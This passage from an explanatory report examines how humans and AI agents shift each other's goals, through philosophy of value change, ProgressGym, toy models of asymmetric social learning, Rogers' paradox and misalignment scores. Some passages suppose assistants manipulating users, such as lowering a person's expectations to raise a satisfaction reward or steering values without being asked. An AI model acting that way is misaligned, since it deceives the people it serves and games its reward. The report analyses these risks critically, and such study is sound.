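Tomašev and colleagues also cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that people should weigh the values of their past, present and expected future selves. In the example above, three years of encouragement score −3 by Joan's quiet-life goals and 6 by her career goals. If the career goals have weight *w* and the others 1 − *w*, encouragement wins when

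6w − 3(1 − w) > 0,

which means that *w* must be more than a third. The result depends on the weights and on the assumption that one point means the same to both selves. An assistant could also tilt the sum by creating a future self who is very easy to please.

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) gives the person a more active role in changing her own values. Callard asks how someone can rationally work towards a value she doesn't yet have. A student may take a music course because she senses that there is something in classical music she can't yet hear. She knows her reason is incomplete, but she can act on it and understand it better as she learns. Joan's new goal would have been partly her own achievement if she had felt that she was missing something, asked for a difficult project, and kept asking herself whether she was beginning to see the point of such work. An assistant could help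 someone do this, as a music teacher does.

In the original story, the assistant does most of this work and Joan finds herself with new values. That is a good reason to doubt the assistant's conduct, even though her life may have improved. The distinction is not always sharp, however, because people often first encounter a new value through someone else. People can also aspire to bad things, so aspiration can justify how a goal changed without showing that the new goal is good.

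### Values across generations

The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* that caregivers have always had to solve a version of the alignment problem. They pass on the values of earlier generations, but they also give children a protected place to explore and invent new ones, because each generation lives in a slightly different world. Gopnik includes teachers and therapists among caregivers, who have to balance guidance against a person's autonomy.

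In Gopnik's comparison, people are the caregivers, and any truly autonomous AI systems would be the children. Joan's assistant has the opposite role, closer to a mentor guiding a human. The comparison suggests that a good mentor should be pleased when Joan rejects its advice for her own reasons. Gopnik also stresses that many people help to raise a child, including grandparents, siblings and unrelated adults, so no single adult's values need dominate. That variety may be missing when one company's assistant advises millions of people in much the same way. Caregivers are also an imperfect model, since they have passed on prejudices for centuries.

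In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) look for a technical way to avoid freezing a society's current values. They propose "progress alignment", in which AI systems learn how human morals have changed and continue that process. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the 13th to the 21st century, trained two language models for each century as stand-ins for the people of the time, and measured each model's values on 19 scales.

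*ProgressGym* sets three tasks. In the first, an AI has to follow values as they change from century to century. In the second, it has to anticipate later values. In the third, the AI learns from a stand-in for humans, and the researchers then train the stand-in on the AI's answers, so each influences the other.

Qiu and colleagues tested methods that follow the latest values and methods that extend the trend. If support for a reform were 30, 40 and then 55 per cent, a straight-line forecast would repeat the last rise of 15 points and predict 70. A second-order forecast would also include the 5-point growth between rises and predict 75. In the task where humans and the AI influence each other, the second-order method scored 38.96 and following the latest values scored 36.65 when the researchers trained the AI directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When they used a reward model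 instead, following the latest values scored 38.65, but both forecasting methods left the AI unable to follow instructions. The researchers call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

*ProgressGym* can test whether a method follows moral change, but not whether the change was an improvement. In its second and third tasks, values count as more progressive the more they resemble those of later centuries. Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as value-neutral because they don't specify a direction of progress in advance, but the score effectively assumes that later values are better. If one century became crueller than the last, an AI that anticipated the cruelty would score well. The data also come almost entirely from English texts, and the researchers report that their models reflect historical values only to a limited extent.

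### Should some values stay fixed?

The case for fixing some values is strongest where a mistake would be terrible and hard to reverse. If a society gradually came to accept torture, an AI system that adapted to the society's changing values would reinforce the shift, while one that kept the earlier values might slow it. Fixed values would also make it harder for AI developers to adapt their systems to a change in values that their own products had caused.

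The argument against freezing an AI's values is that every generation has been wrong about something. If people had built AI systems while slavery was widely accepted, fixing the values of the day could have helped to preserve it. We may have similar blind spots, and we can't leave them out of the values we freeze because we don't know what they are. Regular updates don't solve the problem either because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, people whose preferences an AI has already locked in may simply confirm them.

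Much of the conflict disappears if the fixed rules limit what AI may do to people, not what people may come to want. A ban on deceiving Joan or cutting her off from her friends leaves her free to choose either life. It also protects the ways people correct moral mistakes, such as argument and contact with those who disagree. That makes it a better candidate for a lasting rule than any list of approved ways to live.

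Even such rules need interpretation. Tomašev and colleagues cite the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, which contrasts rules, which are predictable but can't anticipate every situation, with judgement, which can adapt. A rule against hiding messages is clear enough to enforce, but how often an honest assistant may praise Joan for working late is a matter of judgement, and the values behind that judgement can change too.

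## Can asymmetric social learning keep the balance?

In asymmetric social learning, AI agents adopt goals from humans much more readily than humans adopt goals from AI agents. People could still change their goals, and the AI agents' goals would mostly follow.

Nobody appears to have published a formal proposal for asymmetric social learning of goals or tested a system under that name, so it is unclear who first suggested it. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Goals* explains how culture shapes what people pursue, but its abstract mentions neither AI nor asymmetric learning. Colas and colleagues proposed part of the idea in 2022, when they called for immersing goal-setting agents in human culture. Oliveira and colleagues propose that AI agents learn values from the culture they operate in instead of following a universal, handwritten code. But asymmetry also requires people to learn less from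 the agents in return, and not everyone would want that. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) suggests that what humans learn from AI agents may in time be just as valuable as what agents learn from humans.

### Three versions of the asymmetry

AI agents could copy humans more. Developers already encourage this by training models on people's ratings, and they could update the models more often. In the nearest formal model, Brennan and colleagues socialise agents through human rewards. But according to *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a research review, it remains unclear whether AI agents exposed to people over time adapt to people's values or drift.

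Humans could copy AI agents less. Maria might take her assistant's advice about routes but be more suspicious of its priorities than of a colleague's. People may do some of this without being told to. Acerbi, in *Cultural evolution and cultural attraction*, argues that humans are wary social learners, contrary to the common belief that they are gullible.

AI agents could also copy each other less. At the furniture company, this would mean closing the shared folder, or letting the assistants read only the notes that planners wrote. Carichon and colleagues give a reason for doing this when they warn that agents who coordinate with one another may end up misaligned with human values without anyone intending it.

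### When AI agents outnumber people

The extension below adds the number of humans and the number of AI agents to the minimal model of mutual learning. Like the original, it is this report's own illustration, and its numerical values are not based on data.

Let AI agents be a share p of the population. At each step, everyone moves a fraction r of the way towards the average goal of the others they pay attention to. If everyone counts every source alike, AI agents get a share p of each human's attention and humans get 1 − p of each AI agent's, so

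β = rp and α = r(1 − p).

The two groups' goals converge at a point β/(α + β) of the way from the humans' starting goal to the AI agents'. Here that fraction is p, so with nine AI agents for every human, the common goal ends up 0.9 of the way to the AI agents' starting goal. This happens even if nobody trusts AI agents more than people, because the humans are outnumbered.

To hold the common goal at 0.2 instead, everyone in a population of 10 humans and 90 AI agents, whether human or AI, could count each AI agent as 1/36 of a human. The 90 AI agents together then weigh as much as 2.5 humans. They get 2.5/12.5, or 0.2, of everyone's attention, so the common goal ends up at 0.2.

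The humans could try to do this alone. But the AI agents would still give nine tenths of their attention to each other and would hardly move towards human goals, so the humans would have to keep their own goals almost fixed too. To do that, they would need to discount each AI agent about 350-fold, so that all 90 together counted for about a quarter of one person.

Besides discounting, AI agents could keep the balance by learning faster than humans, which is the purest form of copying humans more, or by both learning faster and ignoring each other. The table shows what each arrangement requires to keep the common goal at 0.2.

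| Arrangement | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans discount AI sources | 7-fold | 351-fold | about 39,500-fold |
| Humans and AI agents both discount AI sources | 4-fold | 36-fold | 396-fold |
| AI agents learn faster, and all sources count alike | 4 times as fast | 36 times as fast | 396 times as fast |
| AI agents copy only humans and also learn faster | 2 times as fast | 3.6 times as fast | 3.96 times as fast |

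The bottom row barely changes as the number of AI agents grows. If AI agents take their goals only from people, the number of other AI agents doesn't affect them, and learning four times as fast as humans is always enough. Ignoring each other without learning faster would not be enough, since the common goal would still end up at 0.47 when p is 0.9.

People are unlikely to reach the larger discounts by being careful. In the 2022 game with chains of players, they copied about a sixth fewer moves from an algorithm than from equally good humans, a discount of 1.2. That discount applied to moves in a game, and nobody has measured one for goals.

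The model makes three strong assumptions. First, it counts p as if everyone met everyone, but AI's influence on a person depends on how much of what that person hears comes from AI. A million agents that never deal with the planners have no direct influence on them, while one assistant that Maria talks to all day may influence her a lot. Second, the model gives each agent a fixed amount of attention. If reading other agents' notes doesn't reduce what an assistant learns from people, closing the folder won't bring the average AI goal closer to human goals, although it would still stop one desk's priority from spreading. Third, the model assumes that humans and AI agents copy in the same way. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) predicts that AI will bring new evolutionary dynamics into culture and not merely speed up the existing ones, which is a reason to doubt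 that a single averaging rule fits both.

### An anchor for human goals

None of these arrangements stops human goals from drifting if something keeps pushing the AI agents' goals in one direction, as competition might. As long as humans learn anything from AI agents, human goals drift in that direction at a speed of βb/(α + β) per step, so a smaller β only slows the drift.

The result changes if something also pulls people back. Let g be a reference goal, and let κ be the rate at which humans return to it:

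h(t+1) = h(t) + β(a(t) − h(t)) + κ(g − h(t))

a(t+1) = a(t) + α(h(t) − a(t)) + b.

Both groups now come to rest. The AI agents stop moving when the pull of human goals cancels the push, which happens at a gap of b/α. The humans stop when the AI agents' pull on them, βb/α, equals the pull of the reference goal, κ(h − g). Human goals therefore end up at a distance of

βb/(ακ)

from the reference goal and stay there. With α = 0.2, β = 0.05, b = 0.01 and κ = 0.05, the shift is 0.05. Without the anchor, human goals would move that far in 25 steps and then keep going.

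Asymmetry is still necessary with an anchor, because the shift in human goals depends on β/α. That ratio is one quarter in the example. If AI agents make up 90 per cent of the population and everyone copies everyone else equally, the ratio is 9 and the formula gives a shift of 1.8. The scale is only 1 long, so the push would carry human goals to the end of it despite the anchor.

People's temperaments and bodily needs might help anchor their goals, since stable individual tendencies can override social learning in Acerbi's models. Other people might be a stronger anchor, since imitation slows changes in values in Rigoli's theory. But this depends on newcomers having humans to imitate. A new planner who learns the job from her AI assistant instead of a colleague would lose some of that stability.

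An anchor made of other people can also move. Suppose each generation takes its reference goal from what people around it want, so that g follows human goals at a rate γ. The drift then returns, at a speed of

βb/(α + β + ακ/γ).

With γ = 0.01 and the other numbers as before, human goals move by 0.0004 per step, a fifth of their speed without an anchor. A reference goal that never moves would stop the drift completely, but it would equally resist changes that people had good reason to make.

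### Rogers' paradox

The averaging model contains no facts about the world, so nobody in it can discover anything. Real people learn from each other partly because someone else may have discovered something useful, and an arrangement that makes people copy AI agents less could make them miss such discoveries. In 1988, the anthropologist Alan Rogers built the classic model of when copying helps a population.

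Suppose the planners need to know the fastest route into the city, and that route changes now and then. The right route earns a planner 10 points. She can test the routes herself, which always works but deducts 4 points, or copy a colleague with no deduction.

1. At first everyone tests, and each planner nets 6 points.
2. One planner starts to copy. Nearly all her colleagues have tested recently, so she is right nine times out of ten and nets 9 on average. Others notice and start copying too.
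3. As copying spreads, more planners copy someone who also copied. When the route changes, the old one lingers, and copiers are wrong more often.
4. Copying stops spreading when copiers are right only six times out of ten. They then net 6 points, the same as testers. If copying spread any further, testing would pay better and some planners would go back to it.

The planners end up with 6 points each, exactly what they had before anyone could copy. Copying takes less effort for each person who does it, but it reduces the fresh information that makes copying worthwhile. This is Rogers' paradox, and it seems odd because social learning has helped humans a great deal. Much of the later research is a search for smarter ways of copying that do help everyone.

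### Adding an AI system to the paradox

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) examines what happens when people can also copy an AI system that has learned from all of them. A peer-reviewed version appeared in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in 2026.

The simulated population has 1,000 people. At each step, the right behaviour has a 1 per cent chance of changing. People with the right behaviour have a 0.93 probability of surviving the step, and the rest have a 0.85 probability. New people replace the dead and usually inherit a survivor's way of learning. Learning alone carries a 5 per cent penalty and succeeds 66 per cent of the time, so the overall chance of success is about 63 per cent. Copying a random person or the AI system carries no penalty. The AI system matches the population average at the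 end of every step. The researchers ran each basic simulation for 200,000 steps and averaged the share of people with the right behaviour over the last 50,000.

The AI system didn't change the average, which was about 58 per cent whether people could only learn alone or could copy the AI system without penalty. The average also stayed the same when copying other humans carried a higher penalty or was less reliable, which made the AI system look better by comparison. This result depends on the simulations, because the printed formulas don't fit the explanation. Under these formulas, copiers get about 92 per cent of the population's average result however many others copy, so copying would never do well enough to spread.

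The researchers then compared several strategies.

**Deciding beforehand whether to use the AI.** In one version, the AI system was unavailable whenever people could expect to do better by learning alone. People relied on it much less, but the population did not understand the world any better.

In critical social learning, people copied the AI system's answer, checked whether it worked, and learned alone if it didn't. If the AI system is right 60 per cent of the time and learning alone works 63 per cent of the time, a person using this strategy is right about 85 per cent of the time. The whole population did better, though the benefit was smaller when the world changed very quickly.

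Beyond a certain point, updating the AI more often added almost no benefit, but updating it too rarely did harm, especially in a fast-changing world.

An AI system that could reliably find the right behaviour on its own, with little effort, considerably improved everyone's understanding. One that learned just as easily but unreliably made that understanding worse unless people checked its answers.

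Collins and colleagues also simulated a loss of skill. Each time a person learned from the AI system, their ability to learn alone fell by a tenth. After seven times, their chance of succeeding alone would be about 30 per cent instead of 63. When people could copy only the AI system, the population ended up worse off than when critical learning had no such side effect. When they could also copy other humans, at a larger penalty, they gradually switched to humans and kept their understanding. A population that had already reached the worse state recovered when the AI system was phased out.

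All of this concerns beliefs about the world, where one behaviour is right and people can find out whether they have it. People can't check their goals this way, so the strategy that worked best for beliefs may be unavailable for goals, or may be available only in a weaker form, such as living by a new priority for a while and then deciding whether to keep it.

The simulations are still evidence against a blanket rule that people should copy AI less. Checking the AI system's answers helped the population, but using the system less didn't. The simulations also show a drawback of having AI agents learn only from humans, since an AI system that matches the human average can't add anything people don't already know.

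### Learning means but not ends

An obvious refinement is to let people freely learn methods from AI agents but not adopt their goals. People would keep discoveries like the machine's strategy in the Max Planck experiment, which players learned without changing their own goals.

Agents may be able to learn plans from one another without adopting the goals behind them. Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024), in *In praise of folly*, review research on why people set themselves odd or even unachievable goals. They suggest that the plans people make for such goals can pass to others independently of the original motivation. For example, a planner could learn from the export desk how to pack a lorry tightly and use that skill to deliver more sofas on time, although the export desk cared only about the cost.

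The separation between means and ends becomes less clear over time. In Rigoli's theory, a means that regularly earns a reward can become an end. New skills can also change which goals make sense to a person. *The dynamics of cultural systems* lists skills alongside goals among the traits that filter what people take up next. For example, an assistant might make it easy for someone to compare prices but no easier to find out how customers feel about delays. She has learned only a means, but the next goal she thinks of will probably involve prices.

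Whether something is a means or a goal also depends on the person. The company's director wants full lorries because they bring profit, but a planner whose performance review depends on full lorries may want them for their own sake. An assistant that passes on "fill the lorry first" to her as a useful technique could be giving her a new goal.

AI can also change what people pursue without recommending a goal. A speech published by the University of Oxford (2026) gives the example of someone who watches a couple of cute cat videos and ends up watching for half an hour without having meant to. It describes this as a small-scale case of preference drift and raises the question of what would happen if chatbots had the same effect in every part of life. A filter that blocks advice about goals would not prevent this kind of change, because it involves no such advice.

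A strict ban on learning ends from AI would also block some good influence. People often ask for help when they don't know what they want. The Oxford speech recommends help that preserves a person's autonomy, modeled on a well-conducted philosophical discussion. Such a discussion may change the person's own questions, which the ban would presumably forbid. A more workable rule might let an assistant tell people what a choice would lead to, but not rank the outcomes for them. Maria's assistant could then tell her that customers rarely mind a two-day delay, which might well change her priorities, but it couldn't put the cheap schedules first unless she asked.

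### Which humans would AI agents copy?

Having AI agents take their goals from humans is less safe than it sounds, because people have plenty of goals they wouldn't want anyone to copy. The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* points out that people are often bad at recognising their own goals, which often conflict. Its author would rather write than scroll through bad news, but scrolls anyway. An AI agent that learned from behaviour would conclude that scrolling was the goal. Asking people what they want avoids this mistake, but their answers leave out whatever they don't know or don't admit about themselves.

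Copying can also go wrong when people know exactly what they want, because people sometimes reward cruelty or dishonesty, and agents like those of Brennan and colleagues would learn that too.

Another difficulty is that AI may already have influenced the people whom AI agents copy. Suppose AI agents closed the whole distance to human goals at every step (α = 1). If β were 0.05, a constant push of 0.01 on the AI agents' goals would still move human goals by about 0.05 every hundred steps, because people would be slowly following the AI agents. The goal gap would stay below 0.01 the whole time.

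Developers could try to copy the goals of people who have little contact with AI. Such people would become harder to find, and they would differ from everyone else in other ways, such as age or income. Copying what people wanted in the past leads to the problem Tomašev and colleagues described, where outdated assistants hold their users back. There are also no uninfluenced human goals to return to, because, as *Gradual Disempowerment* notes, what people want has always come largely from their culture. Developers can only aim to limit AI's influence, and someone has to decide why it deserves a limit when the influence of advertisers and employers doesn't.

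AI agents would also learn more from some humans than from others. Collins and colleagues warn that in practice AI systems learn from the most readily available data, which underrepresents most of the world's people. In their model, however, the AI system learns from the average of everyone.

Power can have the same effect as abundant data. Suppose twelve planners care only about punctuality (0) and a director cares only about cost (1). The director never changes her mind, and the assistants give her approval as much weight as that of ten planners. The assistants copy only the humans, matching their weighted average at every step. This average starts at 10/22, or about 0.45. The planners copy only the assistants, moving a twentieth of the way towards them at each step. As the planners move, the average rises too. After about 30 steps the planners have come halfway to the director's goal,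 and in the end they adopt it completely.

The AI agents in this example took all their goals from humans, yet they pass on one person's priority to twelve others who may never have discussed it with her. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the assistants could be directly aligned with the director who operates them without being socially aligned with everyone they affect. An anchor or a limit on any one person's weight would give the planners some protection, but asymmetric learning alone provides neither.

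### Who would enforce it?

Nobody can order people to discount what an AI agent wants, but a regulator could try to encourage this by requiring AI agents to identify themselves. The labels could instead make people copy the agents more, at least in judgements where they expect a machine to be accurate. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, the AI's answers had less influence on people who believed the answers came from a human.

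Developers have more control over what AI agents learn. They can choose the training data, decide which messages an agent may read, and update it from people's answers more often than from other agents' output. But they would need to know which data came from people, and a growing amount of human writing passes through an AI assistant before it is published. Filtering by content isn't enough either. In experiments on subliminal learning, one model's favourite animal passed to another through lists of numbers.

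A developer who got all of this right would still have to maintain it. Later training that rewards only finished tasks can undo what Brennan and colleagues' agents learned from people, and does so more easily when their memory is limited. Competitors who skip the restrictions may also gain an advantage. If one furniture company closes its shared folder and another leaves it open, the second company's assistants will pick up useful tricks sooner. Checks on AI agents can also lapse while everyone behaves well, as they can in the farming game of *Interactive Alignment*.

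The two kinds of learning also differ in how easily people notice a failure. Customers soon notice if an assistant ignores their wishes, and many will switch to another. They are much less likely to notice that they have begun to want what the assistant is good at providing, and the company that sells it has little reason to tell them.

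## What other mechanisms are proposed, and how could their success be measured?

Asymmetric social learning is hard to maintain if people don't notice their own goals changing. Researchers have proposed other ways to keep the goals of humans and AI agents acceptable. Humans and agents could adapt to each other within limits, designers could restrict the goals that agents set for themselves, and societies could reform the institutions around AI or deliberately protect diversity. The evidence for these ideas comes mostly from theory and small simulations. To judge any of them, we would need to measure how much humans and agents have each changed the other's goals.

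### Mutual adaptation

In *Co-Alignment*, Li and Song (2025) propose that the human and the AI should both adapt, and they tested this in a navigation game. An AI agent has to cross an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles but sees only a 3-by-3 patch of it. Its human partner sees the whole map and sends short messages, such as a compass direction or a number. The pair succeeds if the agent reaches its destination within 80 steps.

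Pairs in which both partners adapted succeeded in 85.5 per cent of runs, compared with 70.3 per cent when only the AI adapted. But the "human" partner was also a neural network, as Li and Song acknowledge, so the experiment shows that two programs can develop a useful code together. The result is evidence about how partners pursue a shared goal, not how they change each other's goals, because both wanted the agent to reach the same square throughout.

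The result is uncertain even as evidence about means. Besides differing in the partner's ability to adapt, the baseline lacked an instructor program and a component that matched the partners' internal representations. Li and Song then tested 15 variants of their system, apparently in the same environment. These succeeded only 3 to 16 per cent of the time, and Li and Song don't explain why every variant did so much worse than both systems in the main comparison.

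The part of their method most relevant to goals is a budget for change. Training compares each partner's current way of choosing with its original one and adds a penalty of

λ × max(0, D − τ),

where τ is the budget and D measures the change. For a set of options, D is the sum of each option's new probability times the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. Suppose Maria, the planner at the furniture company, chooses the punctual schedule over the cheap one 80 per cent of the time in January. If she later chooses it 70 per cent of the time, D is about 0.03, and if she falls to 45 per cent, D is about 0.30. With a budget of 0.1, the smaller change costs nothing and the larger one exceeds the budget by 0.2.

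Li and Song could apply this penalty to the human side because they were training it. With a real person like Maria, developers could penalise only the assistant, and they would first have to find out how she used to choose. The budget also treats a change she would welcome like one she would regret.

### Managing a person's trust

Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, want agents to include people's state of mind in their planning. At each step, the situation consists of the visible state of the task, e, and the person's hidden state, p, which includes trust, expectations and comfort. The agent estimates p from cues such as speech or facial expression, and predicts how its next action, a, would change it. It then tries to balance two rewards,

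r_task(e, a) and r_sat(e, p, a),

for progress on the task and for the person's satisfaction. A robot whose user is losing trust in it might slow down or explain its movements, giving up some speed to repair the relationship.

The paper appeared in a conference track for new ideas, and its evidence is a preliminary study with a four-legged robot. Researchers told students to steer the robot to a target either competently or incompetently. Observers who didn't know the instructions mostly noticed the difference. The rank correlation between instructed and perceived competence was 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match. This supports the modest premise that a robot's movements affect what people think of it. But humans steered the robot, so no AI agent adapted to anyone, and the study didn't measure values or goals.

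An agent that can improve someone's state of mind can use the same ability to manipulate them, a problem Tsoi and colleagues call "influential inseparability". They reply that agents influence people anyway, and that designers can only build safeguards against influence that their system represents. This is a good argument for modelling trust, but it doesn't justify rewarding the agent for satisfaction. Suppose satisfaction is the quality of a schedule minus the quality Maria expected, both out of 10. If she expects an 8 and gets an 8, her satisfaction is 0. The assistant could raise it to 2 by finding a perfect schedule, or to 3 by persuading her to expect a 5 and then giving her the same schedule.

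Tsoi and colleagues suggest limiting how fast an agent may change a person's trust and rewarding the agent for preserving the person's autonomy, but they have not built either safeguard. The limit would still allow slow manipulation, since a cap of one point a week permits 52 points a year. It could also discourage an assistant from admitting a serious mistake, because the admission ought to lower trust at once.

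### Bounds for agents that set their own goals

An autotelic agent poses a different problem, because it needs some freedom to explore. A curious household robot might spend its time on whatever surprises it, search someone's bag or break a vase. The autonomy-alignment problem is how to keep such an agent's goals useful and acceptable without removing the freedom it needs to learn. In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025) stress the practical concern that an unguided robot may waste time learning things its users don't need.

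Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, propose a framework with three levels:

- A **purpose** is what a person wants from the robot, such as fruit sorted into different containers.
- A **desire** is the robot's internal version of that purpose, general enough to apply in any kitchen. Designers can build it in, or the robot can learn it from its user.
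- A **goal** is what the desire amounts to in one particular place, for example bananas in the basket and pineapples in the case.

The robot chooses its own goals and practises the skills they require, but its desires direct the exploration. A desire matches a purpose if both correspond to the same states of the world wherever the robot works. A robot that had learned "yellow things go in the basket" would seem to sort fruit correctly in a kitchen where bananas were the only yellow objects, but it would make mistakes once there were lemons.

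The framework also needs a rule for conflicts between desires. Designers can rank desires strictly, so that the robot must fully satisfy safety before anything else counts, or they can let the robot trade them off. Trade-offs are more flexible but riskier. If safety has a weight of 5 and cleaning a weight of 1, an action that lowers safety by 0.1 and improves cleaning by 0.6 still raises the total score by 0.1. A strict ranking would forbid that action, but it might also stop a robot from acting at all if the robot can never be completely sure of being safe.

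Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate the framework with an invented scenario and leave the wider problem of aligning AI with human values outside their scope. The framework's main weakness for multi-agent alignment is that it doesn't model the robot's influence on people's purposes. Such influence could arise in two ways in their scenario. The user refines her instructions after watching the robot, so its behavior may shape what she asks for next. The robot also has a built-in desire to be near a smiling person, which could give it a reason to make people smile.

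### Aligning institutions as well as AI

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning AI systems and institutions at the same time to prevent failures of social alignment, where an AI system serves its operator but harms others. The paper argues that values lose their meaning as they pass from individuals to markets. A person wants meaningful connection with friends, but a social media platform counts daily users, its advertisers count views, and its investors look at quarterly revenue. At the furniture company, a customer's wish to have a sofa before her daughter's wedding might become an average delivery time, and then a cost per delivery.

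One proposed remedy is a "thick model of value", which records why someone cares about something and how it relates to her other values, information that a ranking of options omits and a slogan leaves vague. Such a model could also help distinguish growth from drift. A new value might count as an improvement if the person who holds it thinks it corrects an error or omission in the old one.

The most developed example is a method by Klingefjord and colleagues called moral graph elicitation. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Some people who first wanted to quote the Bible said, on reflection, that they cared about the girl being able to talk to mentors with more experience of life. Participants then judge whether someone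 becomes wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. Their judgements form a graph, which an algorithm uses to identify the values the group considers wisest.

Edelman and colleagues report that 89 per cent of a representative sample of Americans considered the process and its output fair, even if their own value didn't win. This is evidence that people accept the procedure, but it doesn't show that an AI system or an institution behaves better as a result. The interviewer may also influence the values it records. Edelman and colleagues warn of this problem in methods based on free text, where it is hard to separate what users want from suggestions they merely accept. They also leave open how to distinguish moral help from subtle manipulation.

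For markets, Edelman and colleagues suggest an intermediary that bargains on behalf of thousands of users and pays AI companies according to how much the users benefit, as judged by the users' own values. This would give a company a reason to care about more than clicks, but also a reason to influence how users describe their lives, because its income would depend on those descriptions. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

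### Protecting diversity

Edelman and colleagues also want to prevent value collapse, in which people drift from rich values towards thin goals that are easy to optimise. Deliberately maintaining variety among AI models and among human communities would be a more direct protection.

Firms could buy their assistants from several developers, and developers could train from different starting points. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that this would help contain hidden preferences, which passed much less easily between unrelated models. But counting brands can overstate the variety. If one model gives 70 per cent of all advice and three others give 10 per cent each, the chance that two random pieces of advice come from the same model is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, slightly more than the 0.5 for two equally popular models. Variety may be lower still if the models learned from the same text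 or from each other's output.

Communities could train assistants on their own members' judgements. In the evolving-norms model of Tomašev and colleagues, two communities whose best values were +1 and −1 ended up at +0.5 and −0.5 when a developer pulled every assistant towards 0. If the pull is a quarter as strong, the same equations give about +0.71 and −0.71. Without it, each community reaches its own best values.

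This kind of protection would preserve a community's cruel customs along with its good ones. Communities also disagree internally, as the players in Oliveira and colleagues' onion-sharing experiment did, so an assistant trained on a group's average might press many members to conform. Those members would need to be free to choose another assistant. And if communities stopped learning from each other altogether, they would avoid picking up unwanted goals but would also miss useful discoveries.

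### A misalignment score for a population

To know whether any of these mechanisms works, we need a way to describe the goals of a whole population. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) defines misalignment as the chance that two different agents, drawn at random, hold incompatible goals. Each agent, human or artificial, holds at most one goal in a given problem area, such as delivery schedules, and an agent without a goal conflicts with nobody.

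If any two different goals exclude each other, the score for one area is the sum of

2 n₁n₂ / [n(n − 1)]

over all pairs of goals, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of agents that hold the two goals and n is the size of the population.

Suppose 60 per cent of a large population puts punctuality first, 30 per cent puts cost first and 10 per cent has no preference. The chance of drawing one agent from each opposed group, in either order, is 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.36. The exact formula gives 0.364 for 100 agents and 0.40 for ten, because the same agent can't be drawn twice. As printed, the formula for mutually exclusive goals also counts pairs in which one agent has no goal, which would raise the score to 0.54. This contradicts the rule that agents without a goal conflict with nobody, so 0.36 is correct.

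Goals can also conflict partly, so Kierans and colleagues give each pair of goals a conflict value between 0 and 1. A value of 0.5 would halve the score in the example to 0.18. For each area, they multiply each pair's conflict value by the geometric mean of the importance the two agents attach to that area, then average the results across areas. They apply this to a shopper, a shop and its recommender system. The score is 0.09 for groceries, where the system saves the shopper time, and 0.42 for household goods, where its recommendations lead her to make late-night purchases she regrets. The researchers chose the conflict values and weights, so the scores illustrate the method rather than measure a real shop.

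An average across areas can hide a serious conflict in one of them. In another example, a self-driving car and a pedestrian may disagree about how to avoid eight kinds of traffic incident. If they conflict completely, the example's weights give the pair a score of 0.70 for collisions with pedestrians. Averaging in the other seven areas, which matter less to the pedestrian, lowers the score to 0.21.

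### Why the score cannot show who moved

Suppose that in January all twelve planners at the furniture company put punctuality first and all twelve assistants put cost first. The score is 2 × 12 × 12/(24 × 23), or about 0.52. If either group adopted the other's goal by December, the score would fall to zero. The formula treats all agents alike, so the score wouldn't show which group had changed. If the two groups exchanged goals, the score would still be 0.52, even though everyone's goal had changed.

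Kierans and colleagues point out that their model describes a single moment, and that researchers can apply it repeatedly to produce a series over time. But a series of total scores still doesn't show whether the humans' or the AI agents' goals changed, unless researchers also record each group's goals separately.

Large numbers of AI agents make the problem worse. If 10 people all want punctuality and 90 AI agents all want low costs, every human is in conflict with every AI agent, but the score is only 0.18 because most random pairs consist of two AI agents, which agree. Kierans and colleagues advise against giving some agents a higher chance of selection, to keep the measure fair. But when a company can run another thousand copies of a model, counting every copy equally is unfair to the people.

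A low score is not always desirable either. In a large population where everyone has a goal and any two different goals conflict, the score is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of people holding each goal, which is a standard measure of diversity. The simplest way to bring it to zero is to make everyone want the same thing. It is better to lower it by reducing the conflict between different goals. For example, if the furniture company offers both a fast delivery option and a cheap one, the score falls while customers keep their different priorities.

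### Four measures to use together

Four measures could together show much of what the score leaves out.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Goal gap | Difference between the average human goal and the average AI goal | Which side moved |
| Human goal drift | Distance between people's goals now and on a recorded date | Why they moved |
| Diversity | Spread of goals among humans and, separately, among AI agents | Whether the average moved |
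| Comparison with less-exposed people | Change among people who use AI a lot, minus the change among similar people who use it less | Whether the change was good |

In the company's original figures, the planners drifted by 35 points, from 80 to 45 on the punctuality scale. The company could compare them with planners at a second branch, who work without assistants and went from 80 to 65 over the same year. Those planners moved 15 points for some other reason, perhaps because fuel became more expensive, so the estimated effect of the assistants is 20 points.

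This estimate assumes that both branches would have changed equally without the assistants. It will be too low if the assistants' influence spreads to the second branch. If planners there picked up a quarter of the effect by talking to colleagues at the first, the full effect would be 20/0.75, or about 27 points.

Diversity needs its own measure because a group's average doesn't show it. Suppose half the planners had started at 100 and half at 60, and all had ended at 80. The average would still be 80, even though every planner had moved 20 points and they no longer differed. Researchers should therefore record each person's goals as well as the group's average.

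They should also measure people at least twice before the assistants are introduced. Keswani and colleagues found that people often answer the same moral question differently within two weeks, so a single early measurement could make such fluctuations look like drift. If the first measurement comes a year after the assistants are introduced, the baseline will include their influence during that year. Whether people's goals on the baseline date deserve protection is a separate ethical question.

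### Which data exist

Existing data cover parts of this list, but mostly record behaviour or opinions.

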